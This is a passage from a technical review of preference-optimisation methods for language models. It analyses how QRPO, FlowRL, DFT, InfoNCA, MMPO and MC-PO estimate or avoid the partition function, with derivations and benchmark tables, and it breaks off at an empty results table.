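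With $s = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, reducing the noise in $\beta \log \hat Z$ to even 0.1 takes about $e^{100}$ samples per prompt, which is more than $10^{43}$, although the paper rounds it to $10^{40}$. Nearly all of $Z$ comes from responses about ten standard deviations above the mean, and no realistic sample contains any of them.

The formula for $\hat Z$ does not apply to small samples, where the main problem is underestimation rather than noise. With ten samples, $\beta \log \hat Z$ is close to the highest reward in the sample minus $\beta \log 10$. It averages about 1.3 and varies by only about 0.6, but the true value is 5. An estimate this low would set every target much too high.

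The quantile estimate is unbiased at any sample size, but it is noisy. For a true quantile of 0.9 and ten samples, its standard deviation is 0.095, while the target implicit reward is only 0.13. The gradient of a squared loss is proportional to the gap between target and prediction, so unbiased errors in the targets average out over many training examples, whereas the bias in an estimate of $\log Z$ does not.

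In experiments with Llama 8B, performance improved steadily with more reference samples when the training responses came from the reference model itself. When a stronger model had written the training responses, one to three samples were nearly enough, probably because almost all of these responses were better than the reference model's.

### Experiments with QRPO

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each method, all using the same reward model. REBEL, one of the baselines, fits the difference between two implicit rewards to the difference between two actual rewards. The first four rows show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last shows the average share of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems.

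| Setting | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air data (%) | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback data (%) | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air data (%) | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback data (%) | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode (%) | 30.2 | 22.3 | 26.1 | 32.7 |

QRPO was best or tied in every row, though often by a small margin. Its lead over DPO on LeetCode is more informative, because converting test results into preferences discards information about how much better one program is than another.

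Knowing $Z$ does not by itself prevent likelihood displacement. On a preference dataset where preferred responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and rejected ones 0.45, training at $\beta = 0.1$ raised the probability of the preferred responses and lowered that of the rejected ones, as expected from the threshold of 0.77. At $\beta = 0.01$ the threshold is 0.95, and both kinds of response lost probability.

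The best chat results came at $\beta = 0.0003$, where only the top 0.25% of reference responses should gain probability. At that value, a response that beats a single reference sample gets a target of 0.002, and one that loses gets −0.998. Training then consists almost entirely of lowering the probability of responses and relying on the network to shift it to better ones. Matrenok and colleagues observed rapid improvement followed by sharp degradation in this regime. For models that must keep many abilities, they recommend several rounds at a larger $\beta$, with fresh responses and an updated reference model each time.

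### Training a network to predict log Z

One can also leave the reward alone and let a second network learn the normaliser. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, do this in reinforcement learning for mathematics and code. Their loss builds on the squared error

$$\left( \log Z_\phi(x) + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} \right)^2$$

where $Z_\phi$ is the output of a small three-layer network that reads the language model's hidden states for the prompt. If the error is zero for every response, the policy equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta} / Z_\phi$. Its probabilities add up to 1, so $Z_\phi$ must then be the true partition function. No one has to calculate the sum to supply a training target.

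In practice, FlowRL divides the log-probabilities by length to keep the gradients under control, because responses can be 8,000 tokens long. As with ORPO, the loss then no longer corresponds to the true total. Zhu and colleagues report average gains of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, on mathematics benchmarks.

The learned normaliser may have had little to do with those gains. In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced it with random numbers from a normal distribution, and average accuracy was 36.19%, compared with 35.61% for the trained network. They also found gradient norms above one million in 55 of 421 steps in the log of a FlowRL run. They blame the short training time, because the small network starts untrained and gets only a few hundred updates, whereas the language model starts with billions of well-trained parameters. Their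 method replaces the network with an average over the responses already sampled for each prompt. It had no such spikes in gradient norm, although it also limits extreme errors in other ways.

Random numbers could do as well for another reason. An error in $\log Z_\phi(x)$ adds the same amount to the bracket for every response to a prompt. When the responses come from the current policy, the extra gradient is proportional to the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ under that policy, which is zero. FlowRL samples from a recent copy of the policy and divides by length, so the cancellation is approximate, but most of the extra gradient should still cancel.

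With a fixed dataset, the cancellation fails. An error in $\log Z$ pushes all the recorded responses to a prompt up or down together, so accuracy matters much more. In this setting, an earlier method called DRO learns the normaliser alongside the policy, using the same regression objective as QRPO. Matrenok and colleagues left DRO out of their comparison, partly because it had no public implementation.

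## Estimate the sum from sampled responses

If the total over all responses has no simple formula, a program can sample some responses, score them and estimate the total from the scores. This works for any score and any temperature. But even an estimate that is right on average can give the wrong loss, and long responses can require more samples than a program can draw.

### History

Researchers in machine translation replaced the set of all outputs with a sample years before preference optimisation existed. The method in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2015) minimises the expected loss of a model's translations, which is a sum over every possible translation. Its sample contains the human translation and translations that the model generates word by word, without duplicates. *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) uses sampling because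 the number of possible translations is infinite. According to *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020), the method raises the sampled translations' probabilities to a power and rescales them to add up to 1 over the sample. Edunov and colleagues found that beam search, which keeps the most likely partial outputs at each step, gave better translations than random sampling at every set size they tried. Generating new candidates throughout training scored 32.85 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while generating them once in advance scored 32.44 but made training 26 times faster. None of these methods corrects for how likely each candidate was to enter the set, so the smaller sum is a new loss rather than an estimate of the original one.

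### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes that correction. Let $\mu$ be the proposal distribution, the one that supplies the samples, and suppose it gives every response a positive probability. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by $\mu(y \mid x)$ turns the sum into an average:

$$Z_\theta(x) = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\, \frac{e^{s_\theta(x,y)/\tau}}{\mu(y \mid x)} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[w(y)\big], \qquad w(y) = \frac{e^{s_\theta(x,y)/\tau}}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

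The estimate $\hat Z$ is the mean weight $w$ of $n$ sampled responses. A response that is unlikely under the proposal gets a larger weight to compensate for being sampled less often. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is exactly $Z_\theta(x)$, even when $n = 1$.

The earlier model has four possible responses, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. At $\tau = 0.5$, the full sum is 0.34 and its logarithm is −1.079. If the model itself is the proposal, each response's weight is its squared probability divided by its probability, which is just its probability. A one-sample estimate is therefore 0.4 with probability 0.8 and 0.1 with probability 0.2, so its average equals the full sum of 0.34.

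The loss needs the logarithm of the sum, and the average of a logarithm is lower than the logarithm of the average:

| Samples | Average of $\hat Z$ | Average of $\log \hat Z$ | Error in the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | −1.194 | −0.115 |
| 2 | 0.34 | −1.122 | −0.043 |
| 4 | 0.34 | −1.097 | −0.018 |
| Exact sum | 0.34 | −1.079 | 0 |

With one sample, the shortfall is exactly $\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, p_\theta)$, where $p_\theta$ is the distribution that the scores define. When the number of samples $n$ is large, the shortfall is about the variance of the weights divided by $2nZ_\theta^2$, which is $0.062/n$ here.

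The gradient is biased too. The gradient of $\tau \log \hat Z$ pushes each sampled response down in proportion to its share of the total weight. With one sample that share is always 1, so the weight has no effect. If the sample comes from the policy and the score is the log-probability, the downward push averages to zero, and training amounts to supervised fine-tuning at any temperature. In the four-response model, the two responses that start with b should receive 5.9% of the downward push, but they receive 20% with one sample and 10.4% with two.

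### How many samples the estimate needs

The number of samples needed depends on how far the proposal $\mu$ is from the target $p_\theta$. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that it is roughly $e^D$, where $D = \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, \mu)$.

The reason is easiest to see when the log-ratio $\log(p_\theta/\mu)$ is close to its average, $D$, for most responses from the target. Nearly all of the sum then comes from responses that are about $e^D$ times as likely under the target as under the proposal. Their total probability is near 1 under the target, so it is about $e^{-D}$ under the proposal. It takes about $e^D$ samples to find one, and until then the estimate is usually far too low.

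The theorem gives a bound on each side. Let $\ell$ be the log-ratio of a response drawn from the target. For any $t \geq 0$,

$$n = e^{D+t}: \quad \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\hat Z}{Z_\theta} - 1\right| \leq e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{\Pr(\ell > D + t/2)}$$

$$n = e^{D-t}: \quad \Pr\left(\hat Z \geq \tfrac12 Z_\theta\right) \leq e^{-t/2} + 2\Pr(\ell \leq D - t/2)$$

Importance sampling can estimate many other averages under the target, but Chatterjee and Diaconis use the normalising sum as the worst case when they prove that this many samples are necessary.

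For text, the divergence adds up over tokens. If the next-token distributions differ by an average of 0.01 nats (units of natural logarithm), a 500-token response has a divergence $D$ of 5 nats, and the estimate needs about $e^5$, or 150, samples. At 0.05 nats per token, the divergence is 25 nats and the estimate needs about $7 \times 10^{10}$ samples. These counts are only order-of-magnitude estimates. If the log-ratio is roughly normal, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2D}$, or 3.2 when $D = 5$, and shifting the exponent by one standard deviation changes 150 samples to about 6 or 3,500.

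The older rule, which sets the sample size from the variance of the weights, often gives a much larger number. Suppose responses have 100 tokens from a vocabulary of two. The proposal picks each token half the time, while the target picks one 70% of the time and the other 30%. The divergence rule gives about 3,700 samples, and the variance rule gives 2.8 million. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the variance squares the weights, so a few rare, very large weights dominate it, whereas the KL divergence averages their logarithms. The variance rule's number is always at least as large as the divergence rule's, and the gap can be arbitrarily large.

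The rule becomes unreliable if the log-ratio varies widely around its average. Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, study the worst case, where only the divergence is known. Estimating the sum to within a fraction $\varepsilon$ can take about $e^{cD/\varepsilon}/\varepsilon$ samples, where $c$ is a constant. They also prove that drawing an approximate sample from the target is easier than estimating its sum. If the target is never more than a fixed multiple of the proposal, sampling to an accuracy of 0.01 takes a number of draws proportional to $\log 100$, about 5, while estimating the sum to the same accuracy takes a number proportional to 10,000. This matters for training because the gradient needs only samples from $p_\theta$. With only a bound on the divergence, however, both tasks can take exponentially many draws.

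The ideal proposal is $p_\theta$ itself. Every weight would then equal $Z_\theta$, so one sample would be enough, but sampling from $p_\theta$ exactly requires the same intractable sums. The current policy is a convenient substitute, but it can be too far from $p_\theta$. In the four-response model at $\tau = 0.5$, the divergence between the two is 0.081 nats, all of it from the first token. A response of 100 such tokens would have a divergence of 8.1 nats and need about 3,300 samples.

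### Discriminative Fine-Tuning

Guo and colleagues apply importance sampling in Discriminative Fine-Tuning (DFT), which needs one good response per prompt and no labelled negatives. They draw samples from the base model as it was before fine-tuning. In their general chat experiments, they also add an instruction such as "You are an unhelpful assistant" to the prompt, so that the samples are likely to be bad answers. Because the sampling distribution stays fixed, they can generate all the samples before training.

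Each prompt has its own running estimate $u$ of the sum, which starts at 1. Whenever the prompt comes up in training, the program takes $B$ of its stored samples, computes their mean weight $\hat w$ and updates the estimate:

$$u \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\, u + \gamma\, \hat w, \qquad \hat w = \frac1B \sum_{j=1}^{B} w(y_j)$$

The second term of the loss then has the estimated gradient

$$\frac{1}{u B} \sum_{j=1}^{B} w(y_j)\, \nabla s_\theta(x, y_j)$$

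The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly earlier samples lose influence on the estimate. At $\gamma = 1$, the program divides by the mean weight of only the current samples. Guo and colleagues introduced the moving average because dividing by this noisy mean biases the gradient.

The weights can be too small for ordinary arithmetic, so the program stores $\log u$. With $b = \log(1-\gamma) + \log u$ and $c = \log \gamma + \log \hat w$, the update becomes

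$$\log u \leftarrow \max(b, c) + \log\big(1 + e^{-|b-c|}\big)$$

Suppose $\log u$ is −120, $\log \hat w$ is −121 and $\gamma$ is 0.85. Both $u$ and $\hat w$ would round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Their logarithms give $b = -121.90$ and $c = -121.16$, and the new value is −120.77.

Guo and colleagues draw the samples at a temperature of 0.7 and only from the 50 most likely tokens at each position, but their formula divides by the base model's ordinary probability, so the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. Even small mismatches compound over a long response. For example, suppose each token in a 100-token response is $a$ with probability 0.8 and $b$ with probability 0.2, and the model is its own proposal at $\tau = 0.5$. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 picks $a$ 88% of the time, which makes the average weight about 800 times too large. Sampling only from the 50 most likely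 tokens has the opposite effect, because it excludes some responses.

### Results on Mistral-7B

Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the preferred responses in UltraFeedback and discarded the rejected ones. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. DFT2 is a version of DFT that takes less compute, and SPIN uses the DPO loss with the base model's responses as negatives.

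| Training | Negatives | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | None | 61.79 |
| DFT | Base model's samples | 62.84 |
| DFT2 | Base model's samples | 62.56 |
| SPIN | Base model's samples | 57.80 |
| SimPO | Base model's samples | 51.40 |
| SimPO plus an SFT term | Base model's samples | 60.13 |
| SFT, then DPO | Rejected responses | 62.98 |
| SFT, then KTO | Rejected responses | 63.04 |
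| SFT, then SimPO | Rejected responses | 62.06 |

DFT comes within 0.2 points of the best two-stage methods without using their preference labels. It beats supervised fine-tuning by about one point, mostly because of higher scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems (48.22% against 45.26%), and TruthfulQA (52.23% against 50.04%). On AlpacaEval 2 it did worse than DPO and SimPO. Guo and colleagues point out that DFT's answers are shorter and that the judge favours long ones, but the win rates they report are already adjusted for length.

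When trained with DFT on MetaMathQA, a dataset of 395,000 mathematics examples, the model scored 79.15% on GSM8K and 28.34% on MATH. An existing Mistral model fine-tuned on the same data scored 77.7% and 28.2%.

### Why estimating a known sum helps

DFT scores a response by its log-probability, and it worked best at a temperature of 1.0, among 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. At that temperature, the exact sum adds up the probabilities of all responses, which gives 1, so the exact loss is the supervised fine-tuning loss. The estimate starts at the correct value, $u = 1$, and updating it can only make it less accurate. Apart from differences in tuning, DFT's advantage over supervised fine-tuning must therefore come from how the sampled estimate differs from the exact sum.

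The departure is probably large because the target is the policy with the ordinary prompt, while the proposal is the base model instructed to be unhelpful. If the two differ by 0.05 nats per token, the estimate needs about 9 million samples for a response of 320 tokens, the longest that DFT samples. DFT uses two samples at a time on UltraFeedback, so their mean weight $\hat w$ would then usually be far below 1.

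A small $\hat w$ has very different effects depending on $\gamma$. The total downward push on the sampled responses is $\hat w/u$, with $u$ taken after the update. On the first visit to a prompt it is:

| Mean weight $\hat w$ | Push at $\gamma = 0.85$ | Push at $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 1 |

At $\gamma = 0.85$ the push is weak for samples that the policy already finds unlikely. At $\gamma = 1$ the program pushes them down at full strength regardless. The results on UltraFeedback show how much this matters:

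| $\gamma$ | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over seven benchmarks (%) | 62.82 | 62.84 | 62.69 | 62.52 | 52.45 |
| GSM8K (%) | 48.22 | 48.22 | 47.84 | 46.47 | 22.14 |

Guo and colleagues take the collapse at $\gamma = 1$ as evidence that the moving average makes the gradient more accurate. But they trained for only two passes through the data, so each prompt's estimate was updated only twice, too few times to average out much noise. The weaker push on unlikely responses seems a better explanation, although they do not report the weights needed to check this.

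Two other experiments also suggest that the gains do not come from estimating the sum more accurately. Increasing $B$ from 1 to 2 raised DFT's average from 62.33% to 62.84%, but the average fell to 62.47% when $B$ was 4, which Guo and colleagues suspect is due to overfitting. Replacing the unhelpful instruction with a helpful one, which should bring the proposal closer to the target, lowered the average to 62.35%. These differences are small, but if the estimate of the sum were limiting DFT, increasing $B$ to 4 and changing the instruction should both have raised the average.

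### DFT2 and the sum of length-normalised scores

DFT computes the base model's probability for every sample during training, so it has to keep a second model in memory. DFT2 avoids this by leaving out the division by $\mu$. (Since neither the samples nor the base model change, a program could also compute these probabilities once and store them.) DFT2 also switches to the length-normalised score, the average log-probability per token. For $m$ sampled responses, its loss is

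$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT2}} = -s_\theta(x, y_w) + \tau \log \left( \frac1m \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{s_\theta(x, y_j)/\tau} \right)$$

Guo and colleagues present this as an approximation to the full-space loss. But the full sum of length-normalised scores, which grew quickly with length in the earlier example of equally likely tokens, grows without limit for any model whose logits stay within fixed limits. Such a model never gives a next token less than some positive probability $p_{\min}$, so a response's length-normalised probability is at least $p_{\min}$ too, however long the response is. There are $(V-1)^{L-1}$ responses of exactly L tokens that finish with the end marker, so

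$$\sum_{y \,:\, |y| = L} e^{s_\theta(x,y)/\tau} \;\geq\; (V-1)^{L-1}\, p_{\min}^{1/\tau}$$

The right side grows exponentially with L, and the temperature changes only a constant factor. With V = 128,256, L = 100 and $\tau = 0.3$ (the temperature that DFT2 used on UltraFeedback), the sum is more than $10^{433}$ even if $p_{\min}$ is as low as $e^{-50}$, and almost all of it comes from gibberish responses.

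This undermines the first of Guo and colleagues' two reasons for dropping $\mu$, that sampled responses score much higher than random text and so account for most of the sum. Sampled responses do score higher, but there are far more random strings. If a sampled response averages −0.5 per token and random text −12, the sampled response's term at $\tau = 0.3$ is about $10^{17}$ times as large as a random string's. There are about $10^{506}$ random strings of 100 tokens, so together they would contribute far more to the sum.

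Their other reason is that SimPO's developers observed that a model's samples all have roughly the same length-normalised score. If so, Guo and colleagues argue, the division by $\mu$ makes little difference. But responses with the same average log-probability per token can have very different probabilities if their lengths differ. For example, two responses that average −0.5 per token, one of 100 tokens and the other of 200, have probabilities of $e^{-50}$ and $e^{-100}$, so their importance weights differ by a factor of about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

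DFT2 does estimate something well defined, however. Without the division, the mean over samples is an unbiased estimate of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[e^{s_\theta(x,y)/\tau}\big] = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\, e^{s_\theta(x,y)/\tau}$$

This total is never more than 1, because log-probabilities are never positive. It weights each response by how often the base model writes it, so gibberish hardly affects the total. The similarity of the samples' scores now helps. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the exponents at $\tau = 0.3$ have a standard deviation of 0.33. The relevant divergence is then only about 0.06 nats, so a few samples are enough.

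DFT2 therefore compares the preferred response with typical answers from the base model. As with DPO, the loss depends only on differences between scores, so the preferred response can become less likely as long as the likelihood of the sampled responses falls more.

### InfoNCA

Sometimes the samples come with ratings. InfoNCA, which Chen and colleagues introduced alongside NCA, uses $K$ rated responses to the same prompt. Its derivation imagines that one of them came from the best policy and the others from the reference model, and asks which one it was. The probability that it was response $i$ is proportional to $\pi^*(y_i \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$, or $e^{r_i/\alpha}/Z(x)$, where $\alpha$ is the temperature for the ratings. All $K$ responses share $Z(x)$, so it cancels:

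$$q_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r_j/\alpha}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} q_i \log \frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\hat r_j}}$$

The loss trains a softmax over the implicit rewards $\hat r_i$ to match the softmax over the ratings. The derivation introduces sampling error when it rewrites this objective as an average over reference responses. Each term in the average then has the weight $e^{r_i/\alpha}/Z(x)$, and $Z(x)$ is estimated from the same $K$ responses, as in NCA.

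This estimate is rough for UltraFeedback, which has only four responses per prompt. When $\alpha$ is very small, the best policy produces only top-rated responses. If 1% of the reference model's responses get the top rating, the divergence is $\log 100$, and the sample-size rule gives 100 samples, which is the expected number needed to see one top-rated response. UltraFeedback's responses also come from various models, so even a large number of them would not estimate the reference model's $Z(x)$ correctly.

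Chen and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.01$ by default, and UltraFeedback's ratings run from 0 to 10. If the ratings enter the formula on that scale, a response rated half a point above another gets $e^{50}$ times as much weight. The best response then gets practically all the weight, so the loss becomes a classification loss with one correct answer and three wrong ones, regardless of the wrong answers' exact ratings.

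All implicit rewards start at zero, so the softmax loss initially pushes the best response up by 0.75 and each of the others down by 0.25. If one wrong response's implicit reward rises to 1 while the others stay at zero, the loss pushes that response down by 0.48 and the other two wrong responses down by 0.17 each. In separate DPO comparisons with the best response, these pushes would be 0.73 and 0.50. The softmax therefore puts a larger share of the downward push on the wrong response with the highest implicit reward.

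Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and compared InfoNCA with several ways of using DPO on the same data. Human judges compared the answers with those of the ordinary DPO model.

| Method | MT-Bench score | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Human win rate against DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best response and a random other | 7.34 | 90.60 | 50.0 |
| DPO, best response with each of the others | 7.22 | 91.60 | 58.1 |
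| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.29 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA, four responses | 7.63 | 92.35 | 56.9 |

InfoNCA did best on both automatic benchmarks, but human judges slightly preferred DPO with the best response in every pair. More responses seem to help, though not at every step. In a separate test that always kept the best response, increasing $K$ from 2 to 3 to 4 raised InfoNCA's MT-Bench score from 7.38 to 7.59 to 7.63, while its AlpacaEval win rate went from 90.7% to 90.2% to 92.4%.

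### Using the preference pair as the samples

Najafi and Fyshe (2026), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, replace the sum over all responses with just the two in a preference pair. Their method, MMPO, starts from an objective to maximise:

$$\log \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)}, \qquad R(x,y) = r(x,y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

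The sum is the average of $e^R$ over the policy's responses, so a program could estimate it by averaging $e^R$ over a sample of them. Najafi and Fyshe instead add only the two terms for the preferred and rejected responses, which gives a truncated sum, as in the translation methods, rather than an importance-sampling estimate.

Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the logarithms of the two terms. The gradient of $\log(e^{s_w} + e^{s_l})$ is

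$$\sigma(s_w - s_l)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \sigma(s_l - s_w)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

It pushes both responses up, and pushes the higher-scoring one harder. Najafi and Fyshe describe this as implicit preference optimisation, on the assumption that the preferred response has the higher score. To encourage that, they add a term like DPO's, $-\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$. Their published code has no true rewards, so it replaces $R$ with a number between 0 and 1 computed from $\beta$, fixed constants and the reference model's log-probabilities.

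The two terms of the loss in the code cancel almost completely:

$$-\log\big(e^{s_w} + e^{s_l}\big) - \log \frac{e^{s_w}}{e^{s_w} + e^{s_l}} = -s_w$$

For example, if $s_w = -1$ and $s_l = -2$, the terms are 0.687 and 0.313, which sum to 1. Since $s_w$ is the policy's log-probability for the preferred response plus a term that training does not change, the gradient is exactly that of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response. Neither the rejected response nor $\beta$ affects the gradient.

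This explains one of the paper's main findings, that MMPO is much less sensitive to $\beta$ than DPO or SimPO. Najafi and Fyshe attribute this stability to rescaling rewards within each batch and implicitly subtracting scores. But if runs with different values of $\beta$ used the same random choices, they would be identical apart from rounding errors.

The experiments therefore compare DPO with supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses. The table shows each method's best win rate against the model before preference training, over five epochs and three values of $\beta$. It also shows the average accuracy on ten language tasks at the same point. Two language models acted as judges.

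| Model | MMPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) | MMPO accuracy (%) | DPO accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135M | 68.09 | 16.29 | 34.08 | 32.79 |
| SmolLM2, 360M | 67.50 | 71.80 | 36.53 | 35.00 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 67.32 | 51.45 | 43.93 | 43.74 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 63.37 | 64.53 | 54.77 | 57.40 |

MMPO's advantage over DPO was largest for the smallest model, perhaps because that model had the most to learn from copying larger models' responses. At 8 billion parameters, DPO did better on both measures.

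The cancellation also affects how to interpret two ablations on the 360M model. Removing the rescaling of rewards does not change the gradient, so the small differences that Najafi and Fyshe report must come from randomness or rounding. Removing the DPO-like term changes the method because it leaves only $-\log(e^{s_w} + e^{s_l})$. The log-probabilities of two long responses can easily differ by 30, while the rescaled rewards differ by at most 1, so training raises the probability of whichever response already has the higher probability, even if it is the rejected one. The win rate still rose slightly, perhaps because many rejected responses are also better than what such a small model generates.

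## Choose which responses serve as negatives

Training makes the responses sampled to estimate the sum over alternatives less likely, so choosing the samples means choosing the negatives. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (Chen et al., AAAI, March 2026) shows that DPO's rejected response already acts as such a sample and proposes a method, MC-PO, for picking better ones.

### DPO as an estimate from one sample

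The derivation uses ranking noise contrastive estimation (RNCE), which relies on the same guessing task as InfoNCA but allows any proposal distribution $\mu$. One response, $y_0$, comes from the best policy $\pi^*$ and $M$ others come from $\mu$. If the response from $\pi^*$ was $y_i$, the probability of the whole set is $\pi^*(y_i)$ times $\mu$ for each of the others. Dividing by the product of $\mu$ over all the responses gives

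$$P(y_0 \text{ came from } \pi^*) = \frac{\pi^*(y_0)/\mu(y_0)}{\sum_{i=0}^{M} \pi^*(y_i)/\mu(y_i)}$$

Training replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with a model built from the implicit reward $\hat r$:

$$p_\theta(y) = \frac{\mu(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)}}{Z_\theta}, \qquad Z_\theta = \sum_y \mu(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)}$$

Both $\mu$ and $Z_\theta$ then cancel, and the negative log of the probability is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RNCE}} = -\hat r(y_0) + \log \sum_{i=0}^{M} e^{\hat r(y_i)}$$

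With $M = 1$, this equals $-\log \sigma(\hat r(y_0) - \hat r(y_1))$, which is the DPO loss with $y_0$ as the preferred response and $y_1$ as the rejected one.

The exact loss for fitting $p_\theta$ is $-\hat r(y_0) + \log Z_\theta$. Apart from a constant, RNCE replaces $Z_\theta$ with $\hat Z$, the average of $e^{\hat r}$ over the $M + 1$ responses. This estimate is crude because $y_0$ does not come from $\mu$. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, let $\mu$ be the reference model and $\beta = 1$. At the optimal policy, the true $Z_\theta$ is 1, but $\hat Z$ with one negative averages 1.37.

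The error does not move the optimum, because at the optimum the classifier's predictions match the true odds and the average gradient is zero. Using more random negatives reduces the noise.

The proposal cancels from the loss but still affects what the model learns. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the optimum when preferred responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$:

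$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left( \frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $\pi_w$ is the best policy of the three-response example, $\pi_l$ is the reference model and $\beta = 1$, training recovers the best policy, which gives C a probability of 0.53. Training on the same data with $\beta = 0.1$ raises the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ to the tenth power, which increases C's probability to more than 0.999.

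Real preference pairs rarely fit the RNCE assumptions. The rejected response is usually the loser of a comparison, not an independent draw from the proposal. The preferred response has won only that one comparison, which does not make it a sample from the best policy. DPO's original derivation from the Bradley-Terry model covers such pairs.

Other datasets fit neither account well. *DCRM* (2025) describes datasets that pair responses from different people or different models. In some of them, the stronger model's response is always the preferred one. The ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ then compares responses from two sources, so training can reward any feature that distinguishes the sources, such as length or formatting.

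### Contrastive divergence and the MC-PO kernel

The exact gradient needs responses from $p_\theta$, and random draws from $\mu$ may be poor substitutes. Contrastive divergence, which Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2002, looks for better ones with a short chain of random steps that starts from a training example. The rule for taking one step is the kernel. MC-PO runs a single step for each preferred response:

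1. Take a pool of candidate responses to the same prompt.
2. Compute each candidate's implicit reward under the current policy.
3. Give each candidate a weight of $e^{\hat r}$ and divide by the total weight.
4. Draw one candidate with these probabilities and use it as the rejected response in the DPO loss.

Suppose the preferred response has an implicit reward of 0.2 and there are three candidates. The push on a candidate is the derivative of the loss with respect to its implicit reward $\hat r$, which is $\sigma(\hat r - 0.2)$. The average push is this derivative times the probability of drawing the candidate.

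| Candidate | Implicit reward | Weight | Chance of being drawn | Push if drawn | Average push, MC-PO | Average push, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

A gets about 2.5 times as much downward push as C under random choice, and 11 times as much under MC-PO. Candidates like A, which the model distinguishes poorly from the preferred response, are called hard negatives.

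The kernel weights each candidate by how its probability has changed from the reference model, although Chen and colleagues describe it as favouring responses that are likely under the policy. All implicit rewards are zero at the start of training, so MC-PO at first chooses at random, however likely some candidates are. At $\beta = 0.1$, a candidate whose log-probability has risen by 10 gets only 2.7 times the weight of one that has not changed.

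MC-PO also counts hardness twice. In contrastive divergence proper, a response drawn from $p_\theta$ would receive a push of 1. MC-PO draws hard candidates more often and then applies the DPO loss, which pushes them harder as well. The formula from Pan and colleagues gives the consequence. If the rejected responses came exactly from $p_\theta$, then $\pi_l$ would be proportional to $\mu e^{\hat r}$, and the optimum would satisfy

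$$\hat r = \log \frac{\pi_w}{\mu} - \hat r + \text{constant}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat r = \tfrac12 \log \frac{\pi_w}{\mu} + \text{constant}$$

Random negatives give the same expression without the factor of one half. Ideal hard-negative sampling would therefore have the same optimum as ordinary DPO with $\beta$ doubled. Some of MC-PO's benefit could come from this stronger pull towards the reference model, and a DPO run at twice the $\beta$ would help to separate that effect from the effect of choosing harder negatives.

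### Experiments with MC-PO

Chen and colleagues trained two fine-tuned models on Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt from different language models. They used the top response as the preferred one, discarded the second to reduce noise, and kept the other five as candidate negatives. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they took prompts from UltraFeedback, had the model write six responses to each, and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to pick the best.

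The table shows win rates against GPT-4, as judged by a Mistral model, on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, another test of open-ended instruction following. Each entry gives the mean and standard deviation over three random seeds. CPO is another contrastive preference loss.

| Model and benchmark | DPO | CPO | MC-PO | Online MC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
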